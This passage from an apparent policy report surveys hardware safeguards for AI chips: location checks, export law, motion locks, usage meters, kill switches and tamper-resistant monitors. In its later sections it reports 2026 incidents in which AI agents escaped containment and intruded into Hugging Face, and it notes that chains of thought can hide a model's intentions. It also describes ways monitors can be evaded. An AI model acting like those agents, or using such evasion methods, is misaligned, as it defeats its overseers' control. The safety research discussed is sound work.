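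Nvidia has described something closer to the landmark method. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the company's software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's own servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says this is about as accurate as looking up a location by internet address. That is probably enough to identify a country, but an estimate based on typical delays gives less assurance than a strict physical limit.

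The agent is open source and can only read data. It works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators, but only the two newer generations support attestation within the service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). So on a Hopper chip, the controller has to trust reports from software on a server that the holder runs.

The service was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that it would do little against smuggling because smugglers could decline to install it. By November 2026, however, Nvidia was reportedly requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not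 automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use the tool to show the Bureau of Industry and Security which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. It says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

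Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not announce when the rule takes effect, which generations of chip it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia also has not said how it will verify locations during an audit. The figure of 100,000 shows that the software works at scale, but it is weak evidence about smuggling, since the customers who enrolled voluntarily presumably had the least to hide.

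The operator near Kuala Lumpur would fall under the new requirement if it rents out its accelerators as a neocloud. A controller relying on the location result should ask whether the chip itself signs each reply, where the nearest landmark is, and whether Nvidia compares the reply time with a physical limit or with an average.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy that it could change. The Chip Security Act would require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. As introduced, the bill also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

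On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott completed an agreement to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported the next day that the finished package had not yet been released and that Congress still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass. The White House had not endorsed the measure as of 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

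According to Eastland, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The word "or" could matter, because if the final text lets a company comply by keeping good stock records, the result might be little better than a sworn statement. An earlier account of the bill listed site inspections, sworn statements and timed signals as acceptable methods, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Much will depend on which methods the Commerce Department accepts.

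The Act would help the government locate chips but would not let it disable them. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor in the House, plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. According to former staff members quoted by the news site Semafor, Nvidia had told congressional staff in 2025 that tracking chips would take entirely new technology, be easy to fool and create security holes.

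The claim about new technology now looks weak. Nvidia was demonstrating its own location software by December 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, from the older Hopper generation. A former Intel engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* did not expect the necessary firmware update to be especially hard. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, but they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

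The objection that the system can be fooled is stronger. IAPS accepts that attackers with moderate or advanced technical skills could manipulate delay-based checks, but argues that the system would still deter most smugglers, especially if a central register listed every chip and where it should be. Someone would then have to fake hundreds or thousands of consistent locations, which IAPS thinks would be impractical for most attackers other than states. AI Frontiers similarly argues that an early sign of trouble helps investigators even when the check isn't fully secure. Both answers hold up if the purpose is to catch smugglers, but they would be much less reassuring if the chip's location were the only thing preventing someone from gaining a dangerous capability.

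The two sides are partly arguing about different things when they discuss security holes. Nvidia opposes back doors and kill switches in general, and China's internet regulator has questioned the company about whether location features could serve as back doors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill prohibits such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes from an earlier text says only that nobody may read the law as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence (a limit on where a chip will work), so a manufacturer could still add one. The location check needs much less access than a kill switch because the chip only has to sign a number, but any new code that handles outside messages can contain mistakes.

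Nvidia also argues that the problem is tiny. It says that the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent, and was very small compared with the computing power China already has. However, court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found. The research group C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, but linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed. These figures are so far apart that it is hard to know how much smuggling there is, and routine location checks would help to settle the question.

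### Machines that lock when someone moves them

Some machines already stop working when they are moved. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip shuts down if nobody can verify its location. A milder version would slow the connections between chips, so that each chip would still work on its own but the group would be much worse at training a large model.

Some machine tools can already detect when they have been moved. The most precise machine tools can make parts for missiles or for centrifuges that enrich uranium, so governments license their export. DMG Mori, a large German-Japanese manufacturer, warns in its catalogues that its machines may contain a relocation security function. The function disables the machine if someone moves it after installation, and the owner has to contact the company or its distributor to get it working again. The company can refuse if it thinks the move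 breaks export rules.

A lock that detects movement doesn't need the machine's position, so it works without satellites or a network connection. It must detect movement while the machine is unplugged, because machines are unplugged for transport. After a move, people decide whether the new location is allowed, and the lock gives the owner a strong reason to seek their approval.

A motion lock works for machine tools partly because they weigh several tonnes and may stay in the same spot for years. Accelerators are lighter, and technicians regularly take servers out of their racks for repair, so a motion lock on each accelerator would keep interrupting ordinary maintenance. A lock on the whole rack might work better, provided that nobody could take the accelerators out without setting off another sensor.

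A manufacturer can also use a lock tied to coordinates to serve its commercial interests, as researchers alleged of the Polish train maker Newag. In 2022, several of Newag's Impuls passenger trains would not start after maintenance at an independent workshop, SPS. The workshop hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out why. They presented their findings at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2023.

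The researchers reported that software on some of the trains contained the coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. If a train stood at one of them for at least ten days, the software stopped it from running. They also found that pressing controls in the driver's cab in a certain undocumented order let some of the trains run again.

Newag denied putting any such locks in its trains and suggested that someone else had interfered with the software. It sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. The litigation was still under way in 2025.

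The reported lock was a poor design for a legitimate safeguard, whoever wrote the code. The railway did not know it existed, so nobody could plan for it or appeal against it, and mechanics spent weeks looking for a fault that wasn't there. DMG Mori tells its customers in advance about its lock and how to get it released. If accelerators had a location lock, the operator near Kuala Lumpur should know exactly which conditions would trigger it and whom to call if it locked a machine by mistake.

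The Newag case also shows that a location lock depends on the position reported to its software. A satellite receiver inside a train can be enough for a lock that the driver doesn't know about, but it would be far less reliable against an operator who knew about it and could feed the receiver a false signal. A chip that has to work out its own location has the same problem. Delay-based checks move the decision to the landmark, but the chip then needs a mechanism to enforce that decision, such as an expiring licence.

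### Chips that do not answer

A chip can send a timed reply only when it has power and its operator is willing to connect it to a network. Chips in a crate or a warehouse can't reply, so this method reveals little about where they are until someone installs them. US authorities have reportedly dealt with this by secretly placing trackers in some shipments of AI servers, according to heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers*. A tracker with its own power can follow a crate of switched-off chips, but it is attached to the packaging or the server, so someone can separate it from the accelerator.

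Chips can also stop responding after installation. A chip that is switched off does no harm while it stays off, but one that is only disconnected from the landmarks may still be training models, and without a lock it could do so for years. The controller can detect the loss of contact if it has a register of the chips that should be responding. If 500 of the 10,000 accelerators stopped responding on the same day, the controller would know that something had happened, but not where the chips were.

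An operator could spread the losses out and report the missing units as broken, so the controller has another reason to insist on getting dead units back. Some sites have honest reasons to keep their computers off the internet, such as handling secret data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests on-site audits for these sites instead.

The time between checks also matters. A chip that responds from Kuala Lumpur every morning cannot do much useful work in Shenzhen in between. If the controller checked only every 90 days, the operator could send 500 accelerators away for 85 days and gain 500 × 24 × 85 = 1.02 million accelerator-hours before they had to be back. Each extra check takes few resources, so there is little reason to make checks rare.

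Even a perfect record of the accelerators' locations would not show who was renting them over the internet. If the customer were in China, every chip would still reply to the landmark in Singapore promptly and with a valid signature.

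## Watching what the machine does

An accelerator can do work that its controller has forbidden while remaining unopened in its permitted building and passing every location check. To catch this, a safeguard has to monitor the work itself. The simplest tripwires for this are much older than AI accelerators.

### Watchdogs and integrity checks

A watchdog timer is a countdown circuit that resets a computer when it reaches zero. Software that is running normally restarts the countdown at regular intervals, for example every second for a five-second countdown. If the software freezes, the countdown runs out and the computer resets.

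The watchdog measures only the time since the last signal, so it trips falsely when a heavy load delays the signal by six seconds and misses forbidden work by a program that sends the signal on time. It is more useful as a check on the rest of the safeguard. If a server's monitoring program crashed, a watchdog could halt the accelerators until the program was running again. Without a watchdog, someone could easily avoid being observed by crashing the monitor.

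An integrity check compares the software's fingerprint with a signed reference, as attestation does, and triggers if they differ. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 already uses secure boot to check its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) with keys the manufacturer fused into the chip.

False trips come mostly from updates, for instance when an operator installs a security fix before the controller has signed the new reference. A check at start-up also misses anything an attacker changes in memory later, though repeating the check narrows that gap. A bigger limitation is that approved, unaltered software can do forbidden work. The same program can train a permitted model or a prohibited one, depending on the data and settings the user supplies. Those differ from job to job, so the controller has no reference to compare them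 with.

### Traffic limits and decoys

A traffic limit trips when a machine sends out too much data or sends it to a destination that is not on an approved list. Suppose the developer's model fills 500 gigabytes (GB), and the storage server that holds it normally sends out only short logs. With a limit of 1 GB a day, a thief would need 500 days to copy the model over the network without tripping it.

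The traffic limit is much weaker on servers that answer customers. If they send 100 million answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, lawful traffic is 200 GB a day, and the limit has to be higher than that. An extra 1%, or 2 GB a day, would be hard to notice and would carry out the whole model in 250 days. A traffic limit also doesn't reveal what encrypted data contains or stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

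A decoy is a file or credential, such as an access key, that has no legitimate use. Any attempt to use it sets off the alarm, so the designer doesn't have to set a threshold for suspicious use. Programs that read everything on a disk, such as backup software and virus scanners, cause false alarms.

Decoys detect only intruders who touch them. If 5 of the 100 access keys on a server are decoys, an intruder who tries 20 at random has about a 68% chance of hitting at least one, but one who needs to try only a single key has a 5% chance. Decoys also have to look real, which is difficult when the suspect is the operator, whose technicians know which keys their own software uses. Decoys are better suited to catching an outsider or an AI agent that has started to explore.

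### Counting the work

Meters come closest to measuring the work an accelerator is built to do. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power. A tripwire could stop the chip when any of these measurements reaches a set allowance. However, Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile holder.

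Petrie, the sealed-enclosure proposal's lead author, has also designed a meter built into the chip, made up of thousands of small security blocks, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The guarantee processor could do the counting instead. Both are still designs, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years before enough chips had such a meter.

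Power is the easiest quantity to measure from outside, because data centres already meter it. Training BLOOM, an open language model, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. The 10,000 accelerators near Kuala Lumpur would draw up to 7,000 kilowatts at the H100's rating. A run of BLOOM's size would be about 2% of that, too little for a meter on the building to pick out. A much larger run would show up, but so would a climate simulation or a large financial model. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

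Combining measurements works better. Researchers have trained classifiers that use power consumption, network traffic and chip activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested how well such classifiers do when the user disguises the work.

### Purposes and proxies

Even a classifier that recognised training perfectly would leave a problem, because most training is lawful. Nearly every behavioural tripwire has this difficulty.

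A rule usually concerns a purpose or an outcome, such as training a prohibited model on the machine or an AI agent escaping. Sensors can't measure purpose, only a proxy such as operations, watts or bytes, and lawful activities can produce the same values. A permitted model takes as many operations to train as a prohibited one of the same size and design, and a backup can send as much data as a theft. Some lawful work is therefore likely to exceed any limit the designer sets, and some forbidden work is likely to stay below it. More accurate sensors don't remove this overlap, because even an exact count of operations doesn't show what they were for.

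The monitor measures a proxy for forbidden work, and its readings for lawful and forbidden work overlap. An operator who learns the monitor's limit can increase this overlap by making forbidden work look like lawful work.

One answer is to write the rule in terms of the proxy that the sensor measures. If the contract allows only signed software to run, or forbids moving data off the storage server, the sensor can detect violations directly. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

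Ansari reports four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos found in thresholds based on training computation. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger model, expand a model after its initial training, or use more computation when running the model instead of when training it. In each case the result may be more capable than the counted operations suggest, so a developer could comply with the threshold while defeating its purpose.

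Combining proxies can also help, since forbidden work that resembles lawful work on one measure may differ on others, but only if the measures are reasonably independent. In an accelerator, operations, memory traffic and power use tend to rise together, so adding a power meter to an operation counter gives little new information, whereas the customer's identity gives more. An analysis from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari cites, recommends pairing measurements of computation with "know your customer" checks, in which a cloud company verifies who is renting its machines.

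The overlap should also affect what the safeguard does when it trips. A broken mesh can justify erasing the keys at once, because there is hardly any lawful reason to drill into a sealed module. A high operation count has many innocent explanations, so it normally justifies only a question or a pause.

### A cap on total operations

Suppose the US government forbade any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations in the hall near Kuala Lumpur, and each accelerator performed 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) operations a second in practice. One accelerator working alone would need about 790 years to reach the cap:

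10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds

All 10,000 accelerators working together would need 29 days, and each would perform only 10²¹ operations.

If every chip had its own cap of 10²⁵, none would ever reach it. If the controller lowered the cap to 10²¹ per chip, every accelerator would stop after 29 days of full use, even if the hall had been running 10,000 small, unrelated jobs. No per-chip cap can stop one large job without also stopping many small ones, because each chip's count is the same in both cases. The controller has to add up the chips' counts for each job.

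The controller needs a signed count from every chip and a way to know which chips worked together on a training run. Labels supplied by the user are not enough, since a dishonest user could label one run as a hundred separate jobs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the connections between accelerators, which could help to verify which ones form a group. It also recommends that such reports protect the chip owner's privacy, because a full record of jobs would reveal a great deal about the operator's business to the controller.

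The count also has to include operations performed on the model at other sites, because a developer can pause a run, save the model and continue elsewhere. If the hall near Kuala Lumpur performed 6 × 10²⁴ operations and another hall performed the same number, each would be under the cap, but the model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵.

Attaching a running total to the saved model would solve this but could cause double-counting. If 10,000 accelerators loaded the saved model and each reported the 6 × 10²⁴ operations already used to train it, adding their reports would give 6 × 10²⁸. The system has to count those earlier operations once and add only the new work. According to Ansari, the guarantee processor's design prevents double-counting. But any chip without a trusted meter could still contribute unrecorded work.

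Cloud companies already log chip-hours for billing, but these records are not enough because each company sees only its own customers, and a customer can divide the work among several companies or countries.

The controller could instead limit the connections between chips so that large groups cannot work together efficiently. One proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would restrict communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 GB a second. Sending a 500 GB model out of the group once would take more than eight minutes, a serious obstacle if the chips have to exchange results constantly.

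Newer training methods exchange results much less often. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, or weights, across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, so a bandwidth limit might still hinder the largest runs. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would hinder those runs without also hindering legitimate scientific computing.

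### Tripwires for AI systems

With an AI agent, the threat may come from the software instead of the operator. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed tripwires that would monitor an advanced AI and shut it down if it appeared to be behaving dangerously.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) point out in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that an AI with full control of its own hardware might remove the tripwires or find a way round them. They therefore want barriers inside the system that keep the AI from disabling its tripwires or learning what they are. They also suggest drawing on research into honeypots, which are decoy systems, to build fake escape routes that raise an alarm.

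Babcock and colleagues' 2017 guidelines divide tripwires into two kinds. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the AI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire responds to something that doesn't depend on how the AI thinks, such as a change to its own code or a program running where it shouldn't. Because nobody knew then what algorithms advanced AI would use, the guidelines advised researchers to concentrate on technical tripwires. They also warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms.

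One form of semantic tripwire has since become practical. Many current models write out their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, which a monitoring program can scan for signs of trouble. But this text is another proxy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research, including work at the AI company Anthropic, showing that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's actual goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

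### Detection and response in 2026

In July and September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got past the restrictions meant to isolate them. In July they also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's reports show how long the alarms and responses took.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began and 54 days after the first internet access. An internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that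 the company missed or did not act on.

The alert came from a technical tripwire that had detected unusual use of internal credentials. It did not point to Hugging Face, and investigators made that connection the next day. OpenAI's technical report describes a shutdown in stages. On 20 July the company blocked the evaluation the agents had been working in. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family.

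Another July case was contained faster. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers while evaluating an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. That hour does not include any time before the activity was detected.

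In August, OpenAI set time limits for responding to worrying activity. Its new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately. Pausing when in doubt is sensible when a pause does less harm than an escape.

The incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. The monitoring raised an alert, but the training run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The time allowed for ruling out a false alarm was half an hour.

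TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a failed kill switch. In reliability engineering, it is a failure on demand, because the safeguard did not act when it should have, even though the sensor worked.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the company had first improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

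Delays like these would also matter near Kuala Lumpur. In two and a half hours, 10,000 accelerators perform 25,000 accelerator-hours of work, and in eight days they perform 1.92 million. OpenAI also ran the machines itself and could read the agents' reasoning, advantages that the controllers of that hall would lack. Babcock and colleagues had suggested testing real-time supervision with varied drills. Setting off the alarm in a drill and timing the stop might have exposed the September fault in advance.

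## Putting the safeguard on separate hardware

When the automatic stop failed at OpenAI in September, staff could still halt the training run by hand. The controllers of the hall near Kuala Lumpur have nobody on site to do that, so their safeguard has to keep working even when the machine around it fails or the operator wants the safeguard to fail. Engineers usually try to do this by giving the safeguard its own hardware.

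Their argument starts from the weaknesses of a monitor that runs inside the system it watches. Such a monitor shares the system's faults, so if a server runs out of memory, the monitoring program may freeze too. Whoever controls the system can also alter the monitor, and the operator has administrator access to every server in the hall. The monitor also stops when the system stops, and it may not start again when a server restarts after a crash.

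In the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) argues that AI software safeguards operate in the same layer as the model they constrain, so a capable enough adversary can get round them.

An internal monitor is therefore fragile, but one on separate hardware may be fragile too, because the two machines may still share a power supply, a vendor or a password.

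### The reference monitor

The classic statement of what a monitor needs comes from a 1972 report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, by the consultant James P. Anderson (no connection with the textbook *Security Engineering*, whose author is Ross Anderson). The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data and allows or refuses it. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

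- The system must always invoke it, so that no request reaches the data by another route.
- It must be tamperproof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The size requirement rules out most ordinary software. If a reviewer can check 100 lines of code an hour, a monitor of 20,000 lines would take 200 hours to review. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, has about 40 million lines and would take 400,000 hours, or roughly 200 working years.

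Separate hardware makes a monitor easier to keep small and to protect, but it does not by itself ensure that the machine always uses the monitor. For example, a monitor in a box beside the accelerator is useless if data can bypass the box.

### Radiation machines and refineries

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the standard example of what can happen without a separate safeguard. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died of their injuries. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

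The company's earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks that kept it from firing in an unsafe configuration. The Therac-25 left most of this to software. In one accident, the operator relied on the failed machine's own display, which showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation instead of the prescribed 202. The patient had actually received a huge overdose.

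The Therac-20 had one of the same software faults as the Therac-25. When users in Chicago triggered it, the machine blew fuses, but the hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so nobody received an overdose. Few comparisons are this close, with the same fault in two machines and a separate safeguard in only one.

Leveson and Turner blame the Therac-25 accidents on poor software engineering, overconfidence and weak investigation of the first accidents, as well as the missing interlocks. The Therac-20's interlocks had helped to hide a software fault, because a blown fuse looked like a nuisance instead of a warning. A separate safeguard can make bad software seem reliable unless someone finds out why the safeguard tripped.

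Separation is now standard practice in industrial plants. In a refinery, the control system keeps temperatures and pressures in their normal ranges. A safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts the process down if temperatures or pressures leave the safe range. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires the control system to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless the control system also meets the standard.

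The standard also lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection that runs in the ordinary control system. If a dangerous overpressure would otherwise happen once every ten years, the plant can claim at best that it will happen once every hundred. To claim more, the plant needs a safety system built to the standard.

### FlexHEG: a guard inside the enclosure

The sealed FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) design by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues applies the same principle to AI chips. The guarantee processor and the accelerator share an enclosure, so an attacker must get past the tamper sensors before cutting or tapping the connection between the two.

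Petrie and colleagues have good reason to keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor. The processor has to accept updates, rules and messages from other guarantee processors, and an attacker could exploit any of these. If the processor could also blow the accelerator's fuses, someone who took control of it over the network could destroy all 10,000 accelerators near Kuala Lumpur, worth $300 million at the earlier price of $30,000 each. The guarantee processor can still stop the accelerator from working, but only reversibly.

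The guard could also be part of the accelerator chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, preferred a separate chip because outsiders can audit it more easily than a circuit inside a secret commercial design. A separate guard could also work with several kinds of accelerator. The main drawback is that a smuggler could divert accelerators before anyone fitted the guards. Pairing the two chips cryptographically would solve this problem, because an accelerator would then run only with its own guard.

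The holder also has to trust the guard, since it sees everything that enters and leaves the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest publishing the guard's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority vote. They note that this may make sabotage easier, because one compromised processor could be enough to interfere with the accelerator's use.

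An enclosure can surround one accelerator or many. A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. However, a single breach exposes everything inside, and repairs are harder. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have only about a 2.5% chance of running for a year without a failure (0.95⁷²). The designer could include spares, or seal each accelerator separately so that technicians can replace a faulty unit whole.

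In 2024, the team behind the proposal called it unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, though they could not estimate the cost per device. That cost is important for export control because a state that had to spend $1 million on each accelerator would probably buy chips elsewhere. The same state might be willing to pay that much to steal one valuable model.

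### A guard on the data path

Petrie and Aarne propose a variant called the interlock to meet the requirement that the system always invokes the monitor. The guard sits on the data path, so data and instructions can reach the accelerator only through it. The guard can monitor the flow, encrypt what leaves, and stop the accelerator by cutting off its data.

The alternative is a plug-in card that requests readings from the accelerator. It is easier to fit, but the readings pass through parts that the operator could alter. An interlock doesn't need to rely on the accelerator's readings, or even on a model of its internal workings.

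Interlocks can also solve the previous section's problem of adding up the operations in a job that runs on many chips. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would then get 5,000 by counting its own 2,000 twice.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, every interlock keeps a list with one line for each accelerator that has contributed, and sends the list along with the data. The receiving interlock compares this list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each accelerator. A's list therefore shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. At about 30 bytes a line, the list for all 10,000 accelerators near Kuala Lumpur would take up only 300 kilobytes.

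The most practical place for a third party to build an interlock is the network card, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Modern network cards already contain processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon uses its own cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart. But an interlock there would miss data that accelerators exchange over the faster direct links inside a server or rack. The enclosure would have to surround the whole group of directly linked accelerators, or those links would need interlocks too.

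A healthy accelerator also loses its data supply if its guard fails. If 1% of the guards broke down each year, this would happen to 100 accelerators in the hall. Ansari therefore calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure, though he considers one processor in one enclosure easier to protect than circuits scattered across a chip.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

Scattering the circuits has its own advantage, because if an attacker disables one, the others still keep the chip from working properly. In the design from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), each of the small security blocks mentioned earlier controls some logic that the chip needs, such as a circuit for addition or a junction that routes data. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on and works only after it receives a valid licence.

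An attacker normally needs to find only one weak point, but with this design must bypass every block without damaging the chip. If each bypass had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip undamaged, about 10 attempts would go wrong over 10,000 blocks, and the chance of getting through all of them without damage would be about 1 in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Petrie suggests putting the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that any physical change risks breaking both.

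The calculation assumes that an attacker has to defeat each block separately, but a single flaw in their shared design could compromise them all. Petrie therefore proposes several kinds of block, some using different cryptography and some using none. The blocks that check public-key signatures contain no secret for an attacker to extract. But anyone who stole the licensing authority's private key could unlock every chip that relied on it, however many blocks each chip had.

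The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a state that attacks openly is a more ambitious goal. A design flaw in the blocks could also stop honest users' work, and nobody can replace a circuit inside a finished chip.

Forzani proposes a much smaller switch, a single circuit that disables or slows the accelerator when it receives a signed trigger from a trusted external monitor. In simulated versions of two simple graphics processors, checking the trigger took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The circuit would take up less than a millionth of a commercial chip's area.

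Forzani's design can deliver the trigger by hiding it in ordinary sentences that a language model has to process. This brings back the original problem, because a trigger that arrives through the model's own computation may fail when that computation does. Forzani also found that analysis of the text could reveal the sentences carrying the trigger.

### A guard outside the machines

The safeguard can be separated further by not attaching it to any accelerator. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to record a fingerprint of all the data that passes. An auditor could later pick some of the fingerprints and require the operator to produce the matching data, which a separate secure facility would check without showing it to the auditor.

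As with site inspections, checking a random sample of records is enough. If the operator has misreported 1 in 1,000, checking 3,200 gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

The design also avoids any processor that both sides must trust. Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre, so the operator can see exactly what the auditor receives. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey in which Ilhan and others found that no single technique for checking a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

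This guard makes it hard to send the results of undeclared work out through the monitored cables, but it can't shut anything down, so the work itself can continue. Someone also has to watch the building for hidden radio links and for people carrying disks out. The controllers near Kuala Lumpur would therefore need the operator to accept permanent monitoring of the site.

### Time, cost and speed

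The estimates below come mostly from the designers themselves, and some figures are missing because nobody has built or measured the system.

| Design | Time needed | Cost | Loss of speed | What it resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software backed by existing chip security | Shortest | Little new hardware | No general estimate | False records, but not a skilled attacker with physical access |
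| FlexHEG added to existing accelerators | 2–4 years if integration is easy | $10–100 million to develop | About 0.5% to encrypt traffic to the wider network; other delays unknown | Attacks over the network and most physical attacks, but probably not a state |
| FlexHEG built into new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years | Manufacturer's redesign | About 3% to encrypt direct links, or 11% for memory traffic | The same attacks, with signals that are harder to reach |
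| Embedded security blocks | Years; new chips only | About 0.5% of the chip's area | No estimate | Attacks on individual circuits, but not theft of the licensing key |
| Fingerprinting at the building's edge | A few months for a demonstration | A small team of engineers | Some delay, not yet measured | Hidden results leaving by cable; does not stop the work |

The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years is the sum of two estimates by Petrie and Aarne. They estimate that manufacturers would take one to four years to change their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace old ones in advanced AI development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, built-in guards would become dominant sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before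 2030. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the technology as needing research and development.

The encryption figures come from a simple calculation. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with other accelerators over its direct links, encryption takes about 75 operations a byte, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second:

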